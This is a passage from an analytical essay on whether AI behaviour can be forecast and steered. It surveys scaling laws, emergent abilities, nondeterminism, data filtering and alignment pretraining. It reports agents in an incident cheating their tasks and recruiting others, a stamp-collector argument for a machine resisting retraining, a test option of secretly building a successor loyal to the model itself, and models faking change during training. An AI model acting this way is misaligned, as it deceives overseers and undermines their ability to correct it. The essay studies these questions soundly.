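| Stored notes | Whenever a user or the system saves, edits or deletes one | Yes, if people know where the notes are |

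The Hugging Face incident shows how much context can affect what an agent does. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, with the same weights. Each had to retrieve a secret code to prove that it had completed its task. Some worked out their code by a shortcut and expected the scorer to find this in their transcripts and fail them, which the agents called being "poisoned". Other agents tried to recruit poisoned ones for experiments that were likely to ruin their tasks, reasoning that they had no score left to lose. A short piece of text that an agent had seen could therefore affect what it did much later in its run.

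The agents were also wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. An engineer who knew the real scoring rules would have had no reason to expect the recruiting. To foresee it, she would have needed to know that the agents had read a paper about the test and what they had concluded from it.

Resetting an agent's working environment would also return its memory to an earlier state, but its posts would remain on the message board, which therefore served as stored notes. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it soon after finding the board.

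This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't come from an experiment. METR analysed only agents that had used the board, and those that found it had often received impossible tasks, so they may have been more likely to cheat anyway. A proper test would give copies of one model the same tasks, let only half of them read the messages, and compare what the two halves did. It would have to include possible tasks too, to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of being given an impossible task.

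Stored notes also make it hard to test a system in advance. Suppose a company tests an assistant that has no notes and finds it safe. A month later, the assistant has saved 20 notes about its user. If each note could be present or absent, the company would have had to test 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of notes. At a minute per test, that would take about two years for a single request, and the company would also have had to guess what the notes would say.

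Explaining a strange answer afterwards is much easier than predicting it, because only one set of notes was there. An engineer can remove each of the 20 notes in turn and repeat the request. If the answer returns to normal when she removes the note about the oven, the strange answer depended on that note. She may miss a cause if either of two notes would have been enough, but she can check all 190 pairs in an afternoon. With NARS, she would also have to restore a saved copy before each test, since every question changes its memory. With a language model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next, she would have to repeat each test several times.

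Memory therefore affects prediction much more than explanation, at least when it consists of readable notes. People can in principle understand what such a system did. Nobody can simply read the weights, however, and removing one fact from them for a test is much harder than deleting a note.

### Experience that nobody shares

Wiener thought Admiral Nelson could take risks because he knew how little his opponents knew about fighting at sea. Nelson could predict them partly because he knew their experience and had fought in the same kind of battles. People predict each other this way all the time. We expect a driver to brake for a child in the road because we would, and because we know roughly how people learn to drive.

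This kind of prediction is much less reliable with a machine that has learned in a different way. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its move 37 in the second game completely surprised Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still discuss the move as an example of something only the machine knew.

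AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. For each position, a neural network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search uses these numbers to explore the most promising lines of play, and the program chooses a move that the search favours. After the game, training adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the results of the search and its estimates closer to the actual result of the game. The adjusted network then plays more games.

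AlphaZero is a good example of what Wang has in mind. Its designers knew this procedure completely and could record every game, so its experience was not hidden from them. But they had not chosen any of the games, and no human player had learned chess from anything like them. Chess experts studied AlphaZero's play and noticed some habits by hand, such as its fondness for advancing pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues suspected that people who search in this way mostly find ideas they already have, so they looked for concepts inside the network. Their method has four steps:

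1. They look for a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer of the network, that represents a concept. Many of the concepts concern plans, so they use AlphaZero's search as well as its network. The list must satisfy certain constraints that define the concept, and among the lists that do, they take the one with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|.
2. They keep a concept only if it contains information that is present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
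3. They keep it only if they can teach it to another AI program that didn't have it before, and this helps that program with a task.
4. They use the remaining concepts to produce chess puzzles, which they give to grandmasters.

A small invented case shows why step 1 asks for the smallest total. Suppose a layer has two units, and positions with a certain feature score 3 higher than others on the first unit and 1 higher on the second. If the list has to separate the two kinds of position by at least 1, the constraint is

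3v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1

The lists (¼, ¼) and (⅓, 0) both satisfy this, but the first totals ½ and the second only ⅓, so the method chooses the second and ignores the less useful unit. With hundreds of units, the method tends to leave out those the concept doesn't need.

In one chess puzzle, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried puzzles like this, then studied AlphaZero's choices in examples of the same concepts. All four became better at finding its moves. Their comments suggested that they understood its plans and hadn't just memorised the moves.

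The experiment had only four players. If the examples had made no difference, and each player had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. The players were also among the strongest available, and the researchers gave them only concepts that another program had already learned. We therefore can't infer from the experiment what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, or whether ordinary players could learn any of it.

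The grandmasters' success in learning AlphaZero's concepts counts against the idea that people can never understand what a machine learns from unfamiliar experience. In this case the obstacle was at least partly temporary. Learning the concepts also made AlphaZero's moves easier for the grandmasters to predict, so understanding what a machine has learned can help people predict its individual actions. But this took until 2023 for a program from 2017, and AlphaZero could use the concepts in the meantime. Schut and colleagues also set aside whatever comes from sheer computing power. If the program finds a move only because it has examined a huge number of lines, there may be no concept behind the move to teach.

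### Whether other machines can do the reading

One can object that a permanent practical limit is as bad as an absolute one. If a company's machines double their output every year while its staff keep reading the same amount, then after ten years the share that anyone reads will be about a thousandth of what it was. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects something like this in academic publishing. He thinks AI will eventually both write and review papers, because it produces text faster than people can read it.

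AI can do much of the reading and show people the parts that matter, but it can also make serious mistakes that are hard to catch. METR says the Hugging Face investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. But one AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent than it was. The investigators tried to check the analysts' work by hand, but short extracts made little sense out of context, and the analysts had written well over a thousand pages.

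The investigators also had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the reading, was honest in its analysis. The same model was behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no case of it lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

Using several machine readers helps less than one might hope, because their criticisms overlap more than people's do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Points raised only by AI reviewers were correct 81.8% of the time, so machine readers do find things that people miss. But AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers.

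Machines that detect the same things probably also miss the same things. Suppose each of three machine readers misses 20% of the errors in a record. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the errors. But if half of each reader's misses are errors that none of them can detect, all three will miss at least 10%, and adding more readers of the same kind wouldn't bring the figure below that.

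Machine readers weaken the objection without removing it. They make it possible to investigate an event that would otherwise take decades of reading, and they may well become more reliable, but the record they have to read is also growing. One of the investigators, in a post that The Code republished, thought they had mapped out the overall story but that understanding such incidents "looks like it is going to get harder".

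People may still be able to understand almost any single event they choose to examine, but they will increasingly depend on machines to flag the events worth examining. If no machine flags an event, nobody has a reason to examine it. Checking a random sample by hand, as the investigators did with their hundred messages, helps somewhat but will usually miss anything rare. If one message in 10,000 matters, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one that does.

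## Which parts of behaviour can be forecast

Forecasts about AI systems work best for an average over an enormous number of cases, and usually get worse as the question narrows to one ability, one task or one answer. Similarly, a hundred messages picked at random will probably miss a rare danger, but they give a decent estimate of anything common, such as the share of messages that contain computer code.

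### The average error

Developers can forecast a language model's loss on ordinary text better than any other part of its behaviour. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or part of a word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that this loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase a model's size, its training text or the computing power they spend on it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

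L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of words or parts of words in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is completely predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later recalculated the constants from part of the same data:

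L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this version to two models from DeepMind that took roughly the same amount of computing to train:

| Model | Weights | Words or parts of words | Loss due to size | Loss due to training | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

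Hoffmann and colleagues fitted curves to experiments on models of up to about 16 billion weights. They used the curves to predict that Gopher's computing budget would have been better spent on a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text. They then trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests.

The formula doesn't show by how much, though. The difference in loss means only that Chinchilla typically gives the right word a probability of 13.9% instead of 13.5%. Nobody could have worked out from the table that Chinchilla would beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, where it scored 67.5%.

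The formula is also easier to get wrong than it looks. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the third term by about 13% for a typical training run. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that such choices can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's forecasts get worse as the planned training run gets larger relative to the runs used to fit it.

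A scaling law summarises what has happened with one training recipe over a certain range, and developers take some risk when they extend it beyond that range. To use it, they need to keep to the recipe, but they don't need to know what any of the weights do.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out that particular abilities can be hard to predict even when the loss falls smoothly as models grow. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day. Addition is a tiny part of what a language model does, so it can improve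 abruptly with little effect on the average loss.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the idea with a score of the form xⁿ. Suppose an answer has three digits, and the model gets each one right with probability x, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the score is x³. We can then work backwards from GPT-3's results:

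| Weights | Whole sums right | Single digits right, on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Under 1% | Under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The right-hand column rises much more steadily. The assumption is crude, since carrying makes the digits depend on each other, but it shows how someone who had counted correct digits instead of correct sums might have predicted the improvement. The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole sum to be right, such as a pharmacist calculating a dose.

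Smoother scores can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, one of the smooth scores in the dispute. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each is correct equally often. A model that always gives option A 70% and the others 10% each averages a Brier score of 1.02. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which looks like an improvement even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

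The same paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concludes that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even when they are measured with continuous scores. Both sides could be right about different abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it growing continuously, which is partly a question of definition. It matters more to a forecaster whether she can find a score that changes in small models and reliably predicts the ability she cares about in large ones.

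Forecasts of performance on particular tasks have a mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, or gets worse and then improves. It also reports that a model's loss corresponds to its ability as long as the training text stays the same, even if developers change the model's size or architecture. This should help developers choose between designs, but it is less useful to outsiders comparing models from different companies, which train on different text.

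Some abilities surprise people because nobody has thought to test for them, so developers have no earlier results to extrapolate from. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon, for example, trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic they liked.

### Trends across successive models

People outside AI companies usually don't know a new model's size or training text, so they extrapolate from the scores of earlier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the highest score has risen fairly steadily, by 14 points a year.

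Epoch also calculates a range that should contain the next record with 90% probability. For the end of 2026, the line reaches about 170, and the range runs from 166 to 176. The width of that range, ten points, equals almost nine months of progress at the current rate. The forecast therefore indicates the general pace, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a model four months ahead of schedule from one four months behind.

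The trend has also changed abruptly before. Models not trained to reason at length before answering had been improving by only 6 points a year. Extending their trend to mid-December 2024 gives a score of about 134, with an upper limit of 139. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came out that month and scored 142.7. Epoch fitted the older trend in hindsight, not as a forecast, but o1's score would have surprised anyone who had extrapolated it. The date of the change is uncertain, because another Epoch analysis puts it in April 2024, months before the first reasoning models.

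Narrower trends seem less stable. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates the longest computer-security task that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, a length of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

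AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This robustness to the choice of past models didn't ensure that the trend would hold for new ones. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction, and that it can't yet tell whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend.

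Part of the difficulty is that the test had become almost too easy for the models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The results show that the model is very good, but the test has too few hard tasks for AISI to measure how good.

GPT-5.5 was unremarkable on the broader index, however. It scored 158.7 and its Pro version 161.7, when Epoch's trend line for the release date was at 160.1. The Pro score is one of the thirteen used to fit the line, so some agreement is expected, but it is still striking that a model could be ordinary by this measure and exceptional by the other. An average over many tests can rise steadily while the score on one of them jumps, so someone responsible for the security of a hospital's computers should be careful about taking comfort from a steady index.

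### One task at a time

A language model's average test score is little help in deciding whether to give it a particular job. Two models may both answer 70% of a test correctly, one because it is good at arithmetic and the other because it is good at law.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) proposes to predict success from what a task demands. The method goes roughly as follows:

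1. Researchers write 18 sets of instructions for rating how much a task demands of various kinds, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A further rating deals with how hard the answer is to guess.
2. A language model rates every question in a collection of tests on these scales. In the version that *Scales++* (2025) describes, GPT-4o gives each question from 0 to 5.
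3. The researchers give the questions to the model they want to assess, and work out its level of ability on each scale.
4. They train a separate program, the *assessor*, to predict from the ratings whether the model will get a question right.

Suppose a model has solved 95% of questions that need level 2 quantitative reasoning and 40% of those that need level 4. If a new question about drug interactions is rated level 4 for quantitative reasoning, the model will probably get it wrong. We can predict this before the model sees the question, and without knowing how it reasons.

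The study reports high predictive power for new questions, including questions from tasks and tests that were new to the assessor. A method that worked only on familiar tests would be of little use to the manager. But the forecasts are still probabilities. If the assessor gives each of 100 jobs a 90% chance of success and its probabilities are accurate, about ten jobs will fail, and the forecasts don't identify which ten. The forecasts also depend on the ratings covering whatever makes a question hard for the machine, which may differ from what makes it hard for people.

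Most users have no assessor and rely on their own judgement. Someone who sees a colleague solve a difficult equation reasonably assumes that the colleague can also add up a bill. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. They collected about 19,000 examples across 79 tasks, in which people saw what a model had got right or wrong and judged where else it would succeed. The judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict them, but they didn't match the models' actual performance very well.

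Vafa and colleagues found that, where mistakes do a lot of harm, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. In an invented example, people distrust a weak model, so they give it only the 20 easiest of 100 questions, and it gets 19 right. They see a stronger model answer a few hard questions correctly, so they give it 80 of the 100, and it gets 70 right. If each right answer saves $1 and each wrong one costs $20, they lose $1 with the weak model and $130 with the strong one.

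Here people mispredict the stronger model mostly because they apply a rule that works for predicting other people. The model might be quite easy to forecast with the right ratings.

### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

If a developer tries 1,000 requests and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, a million requests from users would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

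She can learn more from the same requests by calculating how likely the model was to give a particular bad answer, even if that answer never appears. She does this by multiplying the model's probabilities for each word in turn. If the answer has four words and the model gives each a probability of 1%, the whole answer has a probability of 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) bases its forecasts on the most extreme of these probabilities. The following invented figures give the general idea:

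| Among this many requests | Probability of the bad answer to the worst request |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00000001 |
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.01 |

Every time the number of requests goes up tenfold, the probability that the worst request will produce the bad answer goes up a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, the worst request among 10,000 users will have a 1% chance of producing the bad answer, and the worst among 100,000 will be almost certain to produce it. The developer can forecast this from 1,000 tests in which nothing went wrong.

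She still assumes that the pattern will continue and that her test requests resemble those of real users, some of whom may try hard to get the bad answer. She also has to know which bad answer to look for. Within those limits, the method gives the pharmacy's manager a needed estimate of how often a mistake nobody has seen yet will occur. It requires the model's output probabilities but no knowledge of its internal states.

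### The same data and a different network

The effect of a network's random starting weights can persist however long the network is trained, even if the network is very small.

Suppose a bank trains a network on old loan records. One input is 1 if the applicant had a steady job, and the other is 1 if she owned her home. In these records, everyone with a steady job also owned a home and repaid the loan, and nobody else had either or repaid. The network calculates

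score = w₁ × job + w₂ × home

and training pushes the score towards 1 for people who repaid. Since the two inputs are always equal in the records, every training step changes both weights by the same amount. Training stops when they add up to 1, but the difference between them never changes:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Score for job and home | Score for job but no home |
|---|---|---|---|
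| 0.6 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both networks make no errors on the old records. Then someone with a steady job and a rented flat applies for a loan. If the bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5, she gets the loan under the first network but not under the second, only because the networks started with different random numbers. No test on applicants like those in the records would have revealed the difference.

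Real networks are far more complicated, but chance affects them too. Ganguli and colleagues mention research on programs that learned Atari games by trial and error, in which changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices, made results hard to reproduce. A developer could train a hundred copies and forecast what share would lend to tenants, but she would have to test a particular copy on tenants or inspect its weights to find out what it will do.

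### The same question and a different answer

A language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question. Developers can switch this randomness off by setting the *temperature* to 0, which makes the model always take the most probable word. The answer should then be the same every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that a model's answers can vary in practice even at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory produce the same answer every time. The company asked a large model from Alibaba about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 words or parts of words. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses said he was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

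The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly, and when two words are almost equally probable, that can change which one the AI produces.

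The order varies because a server processes many people's requests together and divides the work according to how many there are. So the answer one person gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user can arrange that.

Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the calculations so that numbers are added in the same order however busy the server is. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new calculations are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

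The same rounding can disturb training. In reinforcement learning, one program uses the model to write answers, a second rewards the good ones, and a third adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The first and third programs usually calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words. When Thinking Machines trained a model without correcting for this difference, its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when they made the two programs calculate identical probabilities, and a standard correction also worked. Someone who had checked only the training rule and the data would have seen no reason for the collapse.

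An engineer who runs a copy of a model to predict the original's behaviour therefore has to match more than the weights and the question. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips also affect the answers. The effect is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of a long chain of written reasoning, much as a tiny error grows in the logistic map.

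However, all 1,000 answers about Feynman gave New York as his birthplace. That detail was easy to forecast even though the exact wording was hard, so forecasts were again more reliable for a coarser question.

### What the forecaster has to know

The methods differ in what they forecast and how far they reach:

| Method | What it can forecast | How far | Knowledge of the inside |
|---|---|---|---|
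| Scaling law | Average loss | To larger models, less reliably as the gap grows | The recipe, but not what the weights do |
| Task scores of smaller models | One ability | To larger models, but only for some tasks | The recipe |
| Epoch's index | General capability of the next record | Months ahead, to within several points | None |
| AISI's trend | Length of security tasks | Until a new model breaks it | None |
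| Rated task demands | Probability of success on one task | To new tasks for a model already tested | None |
| Users' own judgement | Success on one task | To new tasks, often wrongly | None |
| Extreme output probabilities | Rate of a specified rare behaviour | From a small test to wider use | Output probabilities |
| Running a copy | One exact answer | As far as the copy runs | An exact copy and identical conditions, but no understanding |

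Forecasters can use most of these methods without the understanding of a machine's inner working that Wang expects its builders to have. So far, the best evidence about what a machine will do comes mainly from measuring its behaviour.

Knowledge of the design is more useful for judging when a measured trend will stop applying. Someone who knew in the summer of 2024 that developers were training models to reason at length had good reason to doubt that the earlier trend on Epoch's index would continue. They would still have needed test results to learn how far above that trend o1 would score.

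## Whether shaping the inputs controls the system

Developers choose most of what a language model learns from, and the users of NARS supply much of its experience. Developers and users can't predict every answer, but they might still be able to make the system's behaviour meet a standard they have chosen and keep meeting it. Wang's fifth premise is that people can steer a general AI in this way. He defended it in April 2012 in a written exchange that Muehlhauser (2012) published as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*.

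### Education or fixed goals

Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on making AI safe and slow down work on making it more capable, so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe. Wang thought this order was wrong. He wrote that if intelligence is a matter of adapting, a friendly AI will mainly be the result of "proper education, not proper design". He compared designers to parents, who can't arrange to have only babies who will never become criminals. He thought people must understand how a machine learns to educate it well, so they have to know how to build one first. He expected people to work out most of the method by dealing with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn by bringing up children.

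Wang did not claim that education would make these machines reliably safe. The goals a system derives from its experience needn't follow from the goals people gave it, as when NARS derived the goal of selling a car. Designers could control all its goals only by controlling all its experience, which he called practically impossible. People also rarely agree on what they want, so they would struggle to specify the right goals. Even a system with exactly the right goals could do damage in a situation it knew too little about. Designers might be able to guarantee the safety of a system whose goals, knowledge and resources never changed, but Wang would consider it an ordinary computer rather than an intelligent one.

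Muehlhauser agreed that a machine's intermediate goals would change with experience. But he thought an advanced machine would protect its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. He took this argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to own as many stamps as possible, and it can expect to acquire 1,000 next year. Its owner plans to retrain it to collect coins, after which it would acquire perhaps ten stamps by accident. The retraining would leave it with about 990 fewer stamps, which is a worse outcome under its current goal. The machine therefore has a reason to prevent the retraining, even if keeping its goals is not itself one of its final goals.

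If Muehlhauser is right, people can educate an advanced machine only until it understands what they are doing. He also thought that anyone who knew its final goals could expect it to achieve them, much as an observer can expect Deep Blue to win. He worried that nobody knows how to give a machine the goals people actually have.

The argument assumes that the machine can tell its final goals from the others and foresee what training would do to them. Wang's *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012) rejects this, because a system with limited resources can't accurately know the consequences of its actions or keep a full record of how it derived its goals. In NARS, the goal of collecting stamps could gradually lose priority while the system dealt with other things, and the system might never have to decide whether to keep it. That seems right about NARS, but other general systems may work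 differently, and a system doesn't need perfect foresight to resist an obvious threat to its goals.

Wang also responds to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had argued that almost any goals would lead a machine to protect itself and acquire resources. Wang thinks a general AI very probably will derive such goals. But he points out that people have them too, and that most people don't pursue them above everything else, because they have other goals. So he would let these goals form but try to stop them from becoming dominant. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the machine's other goals being decent, and the machine would have to get those from its education.

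### Whether machines resemble children

A reader of the dialogue objected that people are terrible at educating children, many of whom grow up to be awful. The reader added that a machine would also lack the drives and physical limits that make most people's behaviour fairly predictable. Another reader replied that children on average grow up to be average people, not Genghis Khan. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

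Parents do rely on much that they never taught. A small girl who hits her brother and sees him cry is often upset herself, so her father can help correct her by saying "look what you've done". The same words would give NARS a fact about crying, and its use of that fact would depend on the goals it happened to have. The objection is therefore strong against Wang's own system, whose design contains no particular goal.

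This argument applies less clearly to language models. They have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may respond to a reproach roughly as people do. But that writing also includes many villains, and a model has learned how they respond too. Training text may partly make up for the missing inborn dispositions, but developers have to find out which of the many characters in the text the model will act like.

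People can also control a machine's training far more closely than a child's upbringing. Developers can train two copies of a model on text that differs in one respect and compare the results, which no teacher could do with a child. Most of the evidence on Wang's premise comes from experiments of this kind.

### Choosing, foreseeing and correcting

Suppose a mother reads her son a story about a clever thief. She has chosen the book, but she may not know whether he will learn from it that cleverness pays, that stealing pays or that thieves get caught. If he takes some sweets from a shop the next day, she can talk to him and hope to change his mind. Steering a machine through its experience involves the same three conditions:

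- *Choosing the input* means deciding what the system takes in.
- *Foreseeing the lesson* means knowing what the system will learn from that input, including how it will behave in quite different situations.
- *Correcting the result* means noticing when the system has learned the wrong thing, and being able to change it.

People can have any of these abilities without the others. Someone who is bad at predicting what a system will learn may still do well if she is good at correcting it, as with the logistic map, but only if she can see what the system is doing.

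### Keeping knowledge out

The simplest way to choose a system's input is to leave something out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing text connected with biological weapons for some of them. They first searched every document for terms from a list, and about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training contained enough of these terms to be flagged. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. For the last phase of training, the researchers also tried a milder filter, which removed only the flagged documents that a small neural network classified as dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

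The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers on the standard test gives a score of 46%, which made it hard to measure what the models knew. On a stricter version, in which the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering didn't seem to harm their unrelated abilities.

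O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them on relevant scientific text totalling about 300 million words or parts of words. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. One such safeguard, called *circuit breaking*, scrambles a finished model's internal states on dangerous topics. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but failed once the researchers trained the model a little more on ordinary Wikipedia text. Keeping knowledge out of a model seems to be much more durable than suppressing it afterwards.

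The protection is still limited. Those 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined person could train for longer, though O'Brien and colleagues think high-quality dangerous text would be hard to obtain. The filtered models could also answer questions well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Filtering controls what a model has learned by the end of training but not the text it takes in later, which matters a good deal if the model can search the internet.

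O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by adding false information about biological threats, written by another language model, to the training data. They expected this to make the dangerous facts harder to learn, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about these threats. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit hints in the test. They had complete control of the training data and a clear purpose for it, but they did not predict how it would affect the models.

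Filtering also seems to work worse for conduct than for facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact because it appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. They also suggest that a model may need to recognise bad conduct to avoid it.

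### Stories about AI

Much of what people write about AI describes machines that deceive or overpower their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes a model behave worse. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights that differed only in their training text about AI. Two of them were also trained on news articles, lectures, stories and similar documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice and acts either badly or well. These extra documents made up about 1% of their training text.

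The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Some of the situations resembled ones described in the extra documents. The others came from textbooks, and the researchers had written no documents for them.

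| Training text about AI | Bad choices in situations like those in the documents | Bad choices in textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs that act badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs that act well | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time. The difference between 45% and 51% is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AIs make models behave badly, especially as it disappears in the textbook situations. The effect of the good examples is much larger, and it carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover. Still, the researchers could afford only one training run for each model, and choosing between two written options is very different from behaving well through several days of work.

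The effect also lasted. After all four models had gone through the same further training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. Tice and colleagues think early examples might matter even more if a model can recognise that it is in training and pretend to have changed, to protect its existing preferences. That is close to Muehlhauser's argument, and if he is right, developers should try to instil good conduct before a model can resist correction. The experiment didn't test this, because models of this size are too weak to pretend in this way.

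Some other results were much harder to foresee. After the further training, the model with extra examples of bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train away when a model has been trained on more examples of it, but they don't claim to have shown this. They also found that a small number of good examples near the end of training worked almost as well as about ten times as many spread throughout. The researchers had no clear explanation for such effects, so they had to find out which training worked by trying it.

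### Bad code and bad character

The best-known case of training on one task changing a model's behaviour in others is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues took language models that normally behave well and trained them further on code with security flaws, given in answer to programming requests without warning the user. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then began to behave in toxic ways in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and an Alibaba model for writing code.

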